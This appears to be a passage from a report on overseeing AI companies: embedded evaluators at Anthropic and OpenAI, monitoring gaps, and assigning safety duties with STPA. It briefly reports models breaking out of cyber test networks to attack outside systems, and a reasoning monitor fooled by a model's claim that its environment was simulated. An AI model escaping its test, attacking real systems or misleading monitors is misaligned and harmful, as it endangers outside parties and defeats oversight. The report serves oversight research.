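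Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had reported in July. The monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second nurse checking a dose can make the same mistake after hearing the first nurse's answer. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so a similar error there could have hidden another incident. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine avoids this problem because the result does not depend on what the model writes.

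## Does placing evaluators inside an AI company change who must act?

Anthropic held transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before anyone read them. An outsider might have found them sooner, but an evaluator who sees only what a company sends can't search its files. An *embedded evaluator* can, because they work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to let such evaluators in. The first arrangements let outsiders see much more than before, but the companies still make every decision about what to do with the findings.

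### Six people from METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions about it.

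CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team is walled off from METR's other staff.

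Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden information. METR had far weaker rights in its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It worked under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit or "meaningful oversight", according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

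CNA reports that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights, and METR is the only organisation Anthropic has named in it. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

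### Accenture's two jobs

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, a much larger company. On September 18, Anthropic announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

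Anthropic was right to put this in writing, because in earlier accidents each party often left a hazard for the other to deal with. But people in the laboratory experiments became less careful even when they knew they were still responsible for checking. An Anthropic engineer who knows that METR is reading the same incident reports may read them a little faster, whatever the company has announced.

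Accenture also sells Claude's services to other businesses. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months earlier, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. The evaluation deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. A mistake by Accenture could then affect several companies, as Irregular's did.

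### Three weeks at OpenAI, then four pilots

OpenAI had tried a small version before either announcement. From July 21 to August 11, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents for misbehaviour. They found new weaknesses, according to METR. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on the same kind of exercise at Anthropic and had also found weaknesses.

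The two evaluators gave OpenAI a private 61-page report. On October 22, ten weeks after the work ended, the public got a summary, which OpenAI could ask the evaluators to redact. OpenAI said it had made fixes, but the evaluators had not verified them. Until somebody repeats the tests, outsiders have only the company's word that the fixes work, as with Irregular's repairs.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests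 for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's job is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and it can set its own priorities within that run. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second, wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, which would be a good opportunity to check the summer's fixes if its scope includes them.

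### Finding a hazard and stopping it

Under the published terms, no evaluator can halt a training run, delay a release or order a repair. The table sorts the evaluators' powers by the five monitoring tasks.

| Task | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Yes, apart from customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Yes, within an agreed scope and from approved staff |
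| Recognising a hazard | Yes | Yes, for the questions each assessor has agreed to study |
| Reporting it | Yes, to the company and the public, with narrow redactions | Yes, to the company; publication rights vary by assessor |
| Deciding what to do | No | No |
| Acting and checking the fix | Cannot act; could report on a fix that its access lets it see | Cannot act; had not verified the fixes from the summer pilot |

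An embedded evaluator would probably have made the biggest difference with the unread transcripts, since Anthropic acted quickly once somebody had read them. At Thiokol, engineers had already recognised the danger. An evaluator there could have told the launch director about Boisjoly's objection, which might have been enough to get the launch postponed, but could not have postponed it themselves.

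An evaluator's report can still pressure a company to act. Managers who have read a warning can no longer say they did not know, and knowing may also oblige them to report an incident. If the warning is public, customers, investors and legislators can ask what the company did about it. The effect depends on whether the company cares how they react and whether the warning comes out before the decision it concerns.

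### When METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic publishes *risk reports*, in which it argues that the dangers from its models are acceptable. They resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed parts of them. One part of the February 2026 report covered automated research, the danger that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI beyond what people can manage.

METR reviewed that part in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. METR therefore thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked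 the possibility that research could speed up a good deal before AI could do all of it.

METR's objection to the argument did not show that the risk was high, because a company can reach a true conclusion from a weak survey. But METR read the report and told the public that the evidence was inadequate, which QinetiQ had failed to do for the Nimrod.

Anthropic did not have to change anything in response to METR's criticism. In its next risk report, published in August, it raised its rating for the risk of *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), which was not the part of the report METR had disputed in May. Anthropic attributed the increase to the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters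 off*. The only rating change that can be traced to a cause therefore followed real break-ins, and there is no sign that METR's criticism prompted it.

Reviews can still improve later reports in ways that a rating does not show. METR published reviews of two parts of the August report on October 20 and November 5, when the report was at least seven weeks old. The second review was again on automated research. A review that late can influence the next report, but the company has usually already acted on the current one. Embedded access might shorten the delay, because METR's staff no longer have to wait for Anthropic to finish the report before looking at the evidence.

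For the August report, Anthropic also gave a copy of its own model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it review the report. A model can read far more than six people can. But any flaw that leads the model to misjudge its own behaviour could also distort its review, so it cannot replace an outside reader.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Boero reports that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The examiners have similar inside access, since they see a bank's internal records throughout the year and can question its staff.

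Bank supervisors also have legal authority. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, can require a bank to correct a problem and penalize it if it refuses. A bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes the findings. By contrast, if METR finds a serious problem, it can ask Anthropic to fix it and tell the public.

Even an overseer with the legal power to act may not use it. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many technology start-ups as customers, failed on March 10, 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank.

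The review blamed the bank's managers and board first, for failing to manage its risks. But it also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, one of the main causes of its losses, but the bank failed before they did.

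Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. NASA managers likewise asked engineers to prove that a shuttle was unsafe. The bank supervisors had the evidence and the authority to act, yet they spent months building a case while the problems grew.

The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that embedding evaluators in a company may not solve the problem, even if they have the authority to stop work. An evaluator with the power to halt a training run might hesitate to use it on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken halt would be expensive and embarrassing. The evaluator would need to know beforehand how much evidence justifies a halt.

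METR has one advantage over the examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. American law keeps most of what examiners find confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors, so the bank's customers could not see the 31 warnings. Fear of publicity might have pushed the bank to act sooner, but publicity might also have started the run on the bank earlier. AI companies have no depositors who could withdraw their money overnight, so the case for keeping evaluators' findings secret is weaker, except for details that would help an attacker.

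### Can six people keep up?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks METR's team is much too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. He also said that six people with an employee's access will receive an employee's volume of documents. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave some things unreviewed.

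Anthropic's filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If six people each read one a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, they would need almost 13 years to read them all. METR's team would therefore have to rely on filters and AI reviewers, quite possibly Anthropic's own. If a shared filter missed a kind of attack, both the company and its evaluator would miss it.

Small teams can still find a lot when they choose a narrow target. One outsider at Anthropic and two at OpenAI found weaknesses in monitoring systems built by the companies' own engineers, in three weeks each. This is good evidence that outsiders add something, and it suggests that six people could test a few important safeguards well. But it doesn't show that they could vouch for a whole company, so Krell's advice to treat the arrangement as a pilot seems right.

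Anthropic's answer is to work with several evaluators at once. More organisations would watch for more hazards, provided they divide the work. If METR, SecureBio and Accenture each assume that another is watching the test networks, those networks will remain unwatched.

### Who chooses and pays them?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence, CNA reports. Even if a company asks for no favours, it can pick reviewers who share its outlook. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it is using its own funds for the work at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

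METR can afford to do so for now. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says the money should come from a common pool or governments in the long run.

The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedding evaluators include that the evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition, because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. Even if its fee did not depend on its findings, Accenture would still have a reason to protect the larger relationship.

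Money is only part of the problem, because even a rich evaluator needs access. If METR offends Anthropic, Anthropic may not invite it to stay, and without access METR has little to evaluate. Diane Vaughan described the same dependence among the bodies that oversaw NASA. Still, METR has so far kept its place despite criticizing Anthropic. It publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it deeper access than it had given any other evaluator. That is encouraging, but one case can't show how a company would respond to a finding that threatened an important release.

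Adding an evaluator also adds a way for secrets to leak. Scott Sagan gave a similar warning about extra guards, who might work for the attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have a real security reason to limit evaluators' access, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when they are limiting it for other reasons.

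### What they may see and publish

OpenAI limits Apollo more tightly than Anthropic limits METR. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, though it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

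Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on that list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an engineer in Boisjoly's position could not raise a worry with them privately. The assessors also cannot read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss problems as they come up.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is much better than silence because readers learn that something is missing, but they still can't tell whether the missing statement concerned a minor fault or a serious one.

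According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Their dismissal may have biased them, but they also knew better than most outsiders where the relevant information was kept. In the same post, thezvi also notes that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that Transluce may not tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

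OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The reply is fair for a first attempt, which OpenAI had no legal obligation to make. But having to ask falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, because few employees need permission to talk to a colleague.

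### How far can readers trust an audit?

On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms for such arrangements. CNA reports that, under these terms, developers should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does well on openness, since Apollo can describe its restrictions in public, but falls short on private interviews. Anthropic's terms give METR the right to challenge redactions openly.

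In January, Brundage and colleagues had already proposed a way to grade audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their findings mostly concern a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions.

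The first level matches best practice at the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI. They set the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, which neither BAE Systems' customer nor the FAA came close to doing.

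METR's access at Anthropic looks like a step towards the second level, because the team can compare the company's claims with its internal records. SecureBio's review of a single chapter is closer to the first. The OpenAI pilots are harder to place because they combine deep access to particular training runs with little insight into the company as a whole. None of these organisations has published a rating of its own arrangement on this scale.

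A grade would help readers avoid giving a six-week review the same weight as a full audit, but it could go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one stops being true. AISI's outdated decision to allow internet access in its tests illustrates the need for this.

The levels measure how much an auditor knows, and even the highest would not give the auditor power over a release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors send their full, unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Board members could then read the passages withheld from the public and, unlike the auditor, could order the company to stop.

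## How can the duties be assigned so that no hazard is left unwatched?

A board's power to stop the work helps only if someone has already decided which findings require a stop and who must act on each. Nancy Leveson developed a method for finding duties that nobody holds, or that two parties each leave to the other, while there is still time to reassign them.

The method is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her account of why accidents happen. In STAMP, an accident happens when nobody keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not a part breaks. A *controller* is any person, organization or device with that job, such as a pilot, an autopilot, a manager or a government agency. It needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it and an accurate picture of its state. In the invented test network case, the testing firm could have closed the outside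 connection and would have wanted to, but it believed the connection was already closed and had no test result to correct that belief.

### Drawing who controls what

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis built on STAMP, and Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turns each hazard into a rule. For the test network, the rule might be that a model under test must not be able to reach any outside machine. If it does reach one, a further rule requires somebody to notice and cut the connection.

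The analyst then draws a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Down arrows stand for orders and up arrows for feedback. For each order, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it too early or too late, or ended it at the wrong moment. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things, and why people might not carry out a correct order.

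The duties determine what feedback each controller needs. In Leveson and Thomas's example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, the brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the speed of the wheels to detect skidding. Similarly, whoever has to keep the test network sealed must know whether it is sealed, so they need the result of a recent attempt to reach an outside address. A diagram of the network isn't enough, because it shows only what someone believed when they drew it.

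Once the diagram is finished, the analyst can look for hazards that no controller covers and hazards that two controllers share. *Engineering a Safer World* gives an example of a shared hazard in the crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore. During the approach, one pilot switched off his flight director, which gives the crew steering guidance, and assumed that the copilot would switch off his too, but the copilot did not. If both had been off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the airspeed. Instead, the aircraft went into a different descent mode, which contributed to the crash.

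### Trying the method on NASA

Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used STPA to examine NASA's plan for the independent technical authority, which the Columbia investigators had asked for. The group listed the safety requirements and traced each one to the people who would carry it out. Five parties had a part in keeping technical standards up to date.

The plan left some duties unassigned. Engineers were to take their safety concerns to specialists with delegated authority, but they had no way to complain about the specialists. Nobody was assigned to make sure managers learned to use the results of hazard analyses. Responsibility for those analyses was so scattered that the group could not tell who would keep the *hazard log*, the record of known hazards and their status. Other duties overlapped. For example, the plan moved some of the work of writing standards from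 NASA's safety office to the new authority without clearly dividing it between them, so each might have left a standard to the other.

The group found about 250 risks in the plan. NASA's own review, based on interviews and meetings, had found about 100, all of which were also on the group's list. *Engineering a Safer World* cautions that the group had looked at more organisations, including Congress and the White House, which explains a small part of the difference. Nobody can tell whether NASA missed the other risks or considered and dropped them.

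In another comparison, engineers from the Japanese space agency and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied STPA to an uncrewed cargo spacecraft. They found every cause of hazards that an older method had identified, and some new ones involving software and human error. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's inventor and her collaborators, who counted the causes they found and did not measure whether the method prevented accidents.

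A full STPA is also hard work for non-specialists. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a project on how public bodies govern their algorithms. Because the method is complex, the researchers asked participants to concentrate on mapping the system, and later used the maps for a full analysis. Two organisations about to share a test could probably get much of the benefit from the map alone. If engineers from both sides drew the test network together, they would soon have to decide who was responsible for watching the outside connection.

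### Duties without a name at AI companies

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. The company is a composite drawn from laws and real developers' published documents.

They found four duties for which the public documents name nobody: keeping the rules on access up to date, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents name somebody who can extend a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can cut it back. Companies may well have assigned these duties internally, but an outside evaluator who has only the published framework would not know whom to contact.

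Even when somebody recognises the danger, the order to shut down an agent can come too late because the alert sits in a queue or approval takes too long. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has added the code to its systems.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts could draw a different diagram from the same documents. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and describe the results as candidates for a company to check against its real controls.

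### Who should carry the main duty?

A diagram can show that a duty is unassigned, but not who should take it on. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) applies a basic rule of dangerous industries that whoever creates a risk, or has the most control over it, should manage it.

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. BP held the drilling rights and had designed the well. Transocean owned the rig, did the drilling, and employed 79 of the people aboard. BP employed eight, two of them visiting managers.

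The government regulator dealt almost entirely with BP. Before the accident, it had never cited a drilling contractor for a safety violation. Transocean, the drilling contractor whose employees did most of the dangerous work, therefore had little reason to worry about the regulator. BP and Transocean each had policies for managing risk, but neither made sure its staff followed them. The Chemical Safety Board found that the two companies were unclear about who should identify and manage hazards, and that this left significant gaps.

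The agency that replaced the regulator cited Transocean after the accident, and in 2013 Transocean agreed to pay $400 million in fines. Michael Bromwich, who had led the new agency, called the old practice of sparing contractors "a misguided act of administrative grace". But the safety rules introduced after the accident still required only the operator, which at Macondo was BP, to run a safety programme. Drilling companies disputed that the agency could punish contractors at all. In 2015 an Interior Department appeals board upheld a citation against one contractor, though the case could still go to court.

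The Chemical Safety Board compared these rules with those of three other countries. The table shows how each would have divided the duties at Macondo under the rules in force when the Board reported.

| Country | BP, which held the lease | Transocean, which owned the rig |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Run a safety programme that covers everyone on the rig | No duty to have a programme of its own |
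| Britain | Design and maintain the well to prevent leaks, as far as reasonably practicable | Take overall control of safety on the rig and send the regulator a safety case |
| Australia | Write a plan for managing the risks to the well | Identify the rig's hazards and show how it controls them |
| Norway | Make sure that everyone working for it follows the rules | Manage safety in the work it controls |

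The British and Australian rules make each company responsible for the hazards it can do most to control. Norway's rules do this too, but they also hold the operator answerable if a contractor fails. The comparison shows that when duties are clear, the regulator knows whom to inspect, though it doesn't by itself show that any of these countries has fewer blowouts. In 2008, Britain's regulator became concerned about human and organisational problems on Transocean's rigs and audited five of them in the North Sea. Its American counterpart was still leaving operators to oversee the contractors.

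A drawback of giving the main duty to the party in control is that this party often has the most to lose from a delay. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* discusses the painkiller Vioxx, which brought Merck, its manufacturer, $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11 percent of the company's revenue. Leveson doubts that a drug company with so much at stake can be responsible for safety without strong outside control. So the party in control should manage the hazard, but somebody else should check that it does.

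The outside firm controls the test network's connections because it built them, so it should have the main duty to seal them. The developer controls the model, its safeguards and its instructions. It also decides whether to let the model run, so it should check that the connections are sealed before running it.

### Instruments with some evidence behind them

The simplest remedy for hazards that neither party claims is to name an owner for every entry in the hazard log. On the Nimrod, the entry for the fire hazard stayed open although three organisations had handled the safety case. The evidence for naming an owner is indirect. In the volunteer's dilemma, people no longer have to guess who will act once the volunteer is known, and in the laboratory, people checked more when they expected feedback on their own work. Nobody seems to have compared real projects with and without named owners.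 An owner also needs the four things that any controller needs. For example, a junior engineer who cannot see the network's settings or spend money on a repair cannot manage the hazard, even if the log names them as its owner.

Separate sources of evidence guard against a false belief that both parties share. The firm might try to reach outside addresses from the test machines, while the company checks a log of traffic between the network and the internet. This measure has the most direct experimental support, because pairs who checked trains independently in a rail simulation did better than pairs who checked together.

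AI agents can make such separation harder to keep. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent that writes code also writes an explanation of it, and the human reviewer receives both together. A reviewer who reads the explanation first is much like the nurse who hears the dose before checking it. Reading the code first might solve this problem, but extra time doesn't.

To check whether anybody is looking, an organiser outside both teams can hide harmless faults in the test and record which team finds each one. On the test network, one such fault might be an unlisted route to a computer that the company owns. Suppose the organiser plants 20 faults, the company finds 16 and the firm finds 15. If their misses were independent, about one fault should escape both (20 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1). If four escape both, the firm has found none of the faults that the company missed, and the two probably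 tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A watcher who catches only 86 percent of faults would still find all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The score also covers only the kinds of fault the organiser thought of. Outsiders found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring, which suggests that deliberate probing works. It is not known whether planted faults also make either party more careful between tests.

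Stop authority addresses the problem at Thiokol, where engineers knew of a danger but could not halt the launch. A contract could let either party stop a run alone but require both to agree before it restarts. Such powers have a mixed record. The UK AI Security Institute used its power quickly, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to use theirs. In 2013, American offshore rules gained provisions on stopping work, but the Chemical Safety Board judged their protection against retaliation inadequate. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand helps. If any contact with an outside address ends the run, the engineer on duty doesn't have to persuade anyone in the middle of the night that it should stop.

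### Instruments that are still mostly proposals

Before a test, both parties could sign a list of the conditions that must hold for it to be safe. This would reveal any disagreement about them. But both parties could be wrong about the same condition, so each one needs to be checked, and the list should record how, when and by whom.

Offshore drilling has a similar arrangement, the *bridging document*, in which an operator and its drilling contractor write down who is responsible for what. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published guidance on these documents in 2013, but the guidance is voluntary and the regulator doesn't review the documents. The Chemical Safety Board therefore saw no reliable way to know how many companies use them, let alone whether they prevent accidents.

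Response deadlines address the problem of each party waiting for the other to act. The deadlines in the AI laws are mostly several days long, and a run like those in Irregular's tests could be over by then. A contract could set a much shorter deadline and a default action if nobody answers, such as stopping the run after 30 minutes without a reply.

The overseer also needs a deadline. Leveson's group warned that engineers would start to work around NASA's new authority if it took too long over approvals. No published trial shows how short a deadline can be before people give careless answers to meet it.

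Having an outsider confirm fixes covers the last of the five monitoring tasks. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control room light misled the operators because it indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, when the valve was actually stuck open. Similarly, a message that an engineer has changed a setting doesn't show that the change fixed the problem. Somebody who did not make the repair should repeat the test that failed. The reasoning is strong, but there are no figures on how many bad repairs this would catch.

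A 2026 opinion column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes a remedy for faults discovered months after a test. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. If the evaluator later found a serious fault in equipment that a client's runs had used, it would have to tell that client, even if it found the fault while working for someone else. The client could also demand to know which of its past runs had used the faulty configuration.

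According to the column, many contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own test, and an evaluator without good records may be unable to answer a client's questions anyway. It may have deleted its logs, or the team that ran the test may never have known which version it was using. Large AI companies can often get answers through their close ties with evaluators, so smaller clients would gain the most.

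The proposal fits the Irregular case well because several developers shared one test environment. But it would not have prevented the break-ins, and it gives no rights to the outsiders whose systems the models attacked. Clients would also have to rely on the evaluator's honesty unless they received a copy of each record on the day of the run. The column cites no contract that already includes these terms.

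### A worked example

The table below is an invented example of how an AI company (the developer) and a testing firm (the evaluator) could divide the five monitoring tasks for a cyber test. Either party can halt a run at any time, so "Decides" refers to deciding what happens after a halt.

| Hazard | Collects evidence | Recognises | Reports | Decides | Acts, then checks the fix | Proof that it was done |
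|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test network has a route to the internet | Firm | Firm | Firm | Company | Firm closes it; company retests | Timed results of connection attempts from every machine |
| A fictional target shares its name or address with a real organisation | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm renames it; company searches again | Search results for every name, dated the day of the run |
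| The model attacks something outside the permitted area | Firm | Company | Company | Company | Firm cuts the connection; company confirms that traffic has stopped | Times of the alert and the halt; response to a planted alarm |
| The instructions give the model a false picture of the test | Company | Firm | Firm | Company | Company rewrites them; firm compares them with the network | Final instructions and network settings, signed by both |
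| The model's safeguards stay off after the test | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company restores them; firm sends a request the model should refuse | Record of settings; the refusal |
| A fault discovered later affected earlier runs | Firm | Firm | Firm | Company | Company searches its transcripts and warns any victims; firm compares the search with its own list of runs | Dated notice with run numbers; results of the search |

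In a real version, each cell would contain a person's name, and a deputy's for nights and weekends. The firm has most of the network duties because it built the network, and the company has most of the safeguard duties. In every row, the party that did not make the repair checks it.

Suppose the firm's network engineer tries to reach an outside address from each machine on the morning of a test, and one attempt succeeds. She calls the company's test manager, who postpones the run. After she closes the connection, one of the company's engineers tries again from the same machine, using addresses he chooses himself. This might take an hour, and it produces two sets of results that anybody can compare later.

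The model attacking something outside the permitted area is the hardest hazard to assign. The company watches for suspicious behaviour because it knows the model best, but it relies on the firm for the traffic record. If that record stops arriving, the company's screen shows no alarms, just as it would if the model were behaving well. The firm therefore tests the system at the start of each run by sending a harmless request to a forbidden address, which should set off an alarm. If the company doesn't report the alarm within a few minutes, the run ends.

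### When a good assignment isn't enough

People can ignore an assignment. BP and Transocean had risk policies that went beyond what the law required, and many of those policies would have satisfied the rules written after the accident, according to ISHN's *CSB* (2016), a trade magazine's account of the Chemical Safety Board's draft report. A government audit later found that some offshore companies still put more effort into documenting compliance than managing risks.

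The same weakness appeared in the case of the painkiller Vioxx, even though every safety requirement for medicines had at least one organisation responsible for it, as a researcher, Couturier, found. Drug companies, doctors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all had a duty to watch for side effects. In March 2000, a trial showed twice the risk of heart and circulation problems with Vioxx as with an older painkiller. The next month, the FDA recommended an animal study of the danger, but Vioxx's maker, Merck, never carried it out, and the drug stayed on the market until September 2004.

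Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow on an STPA diagram means only that somebody can send an order, not that anybody will obey it. An overseer needs measurements to find out what people actually do. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how long it takes to act on an alert, how much code each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the rules exist and how old they are. They propose publishing totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

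Naming a single owner can also remove a useful second check. Suppose two parties share a duty with no named owner, and each catches 70 percent of hazards. If their errors are independent, together they miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If one becomes the owner and improves to 90 percent while the other stops looking, they miss 10 percent. If the other still catches 70 percent, they miss only 3 percent (0.1 × 0.3). The owner should therefore be answerable for the hazard, but the other party should keep looking for it, and the contract should list that second check as a separate duty.

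A detailed list may also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. The six hazards in the table don't include a tester's stolen password, for example. British offshore law deals with this by setting companies the goal of reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody had listed a hazard. The Chemical Safety Board criticised the American rules for having no such goal.

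A testing contract could also require anyone who notices an unlisted hazard to make a phone call within the hour, and leave the rest to the person who answers. This would be safer than making whoever notices the hazard responsible for it until the two parties agree on somebody else. If that responsibility brings a lot of work, people will have a reason not to notice hazards.

Assignments also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might grant one exception after another, remove alarms that have never caught anything and give the same reviewers more code to read. Each change may be sensible, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. A new model can suddenly have the same effect, because the company tuned its monitoring to the old one. The company and the firm would need to review their table whenever the model changes, even if the contract has years left.
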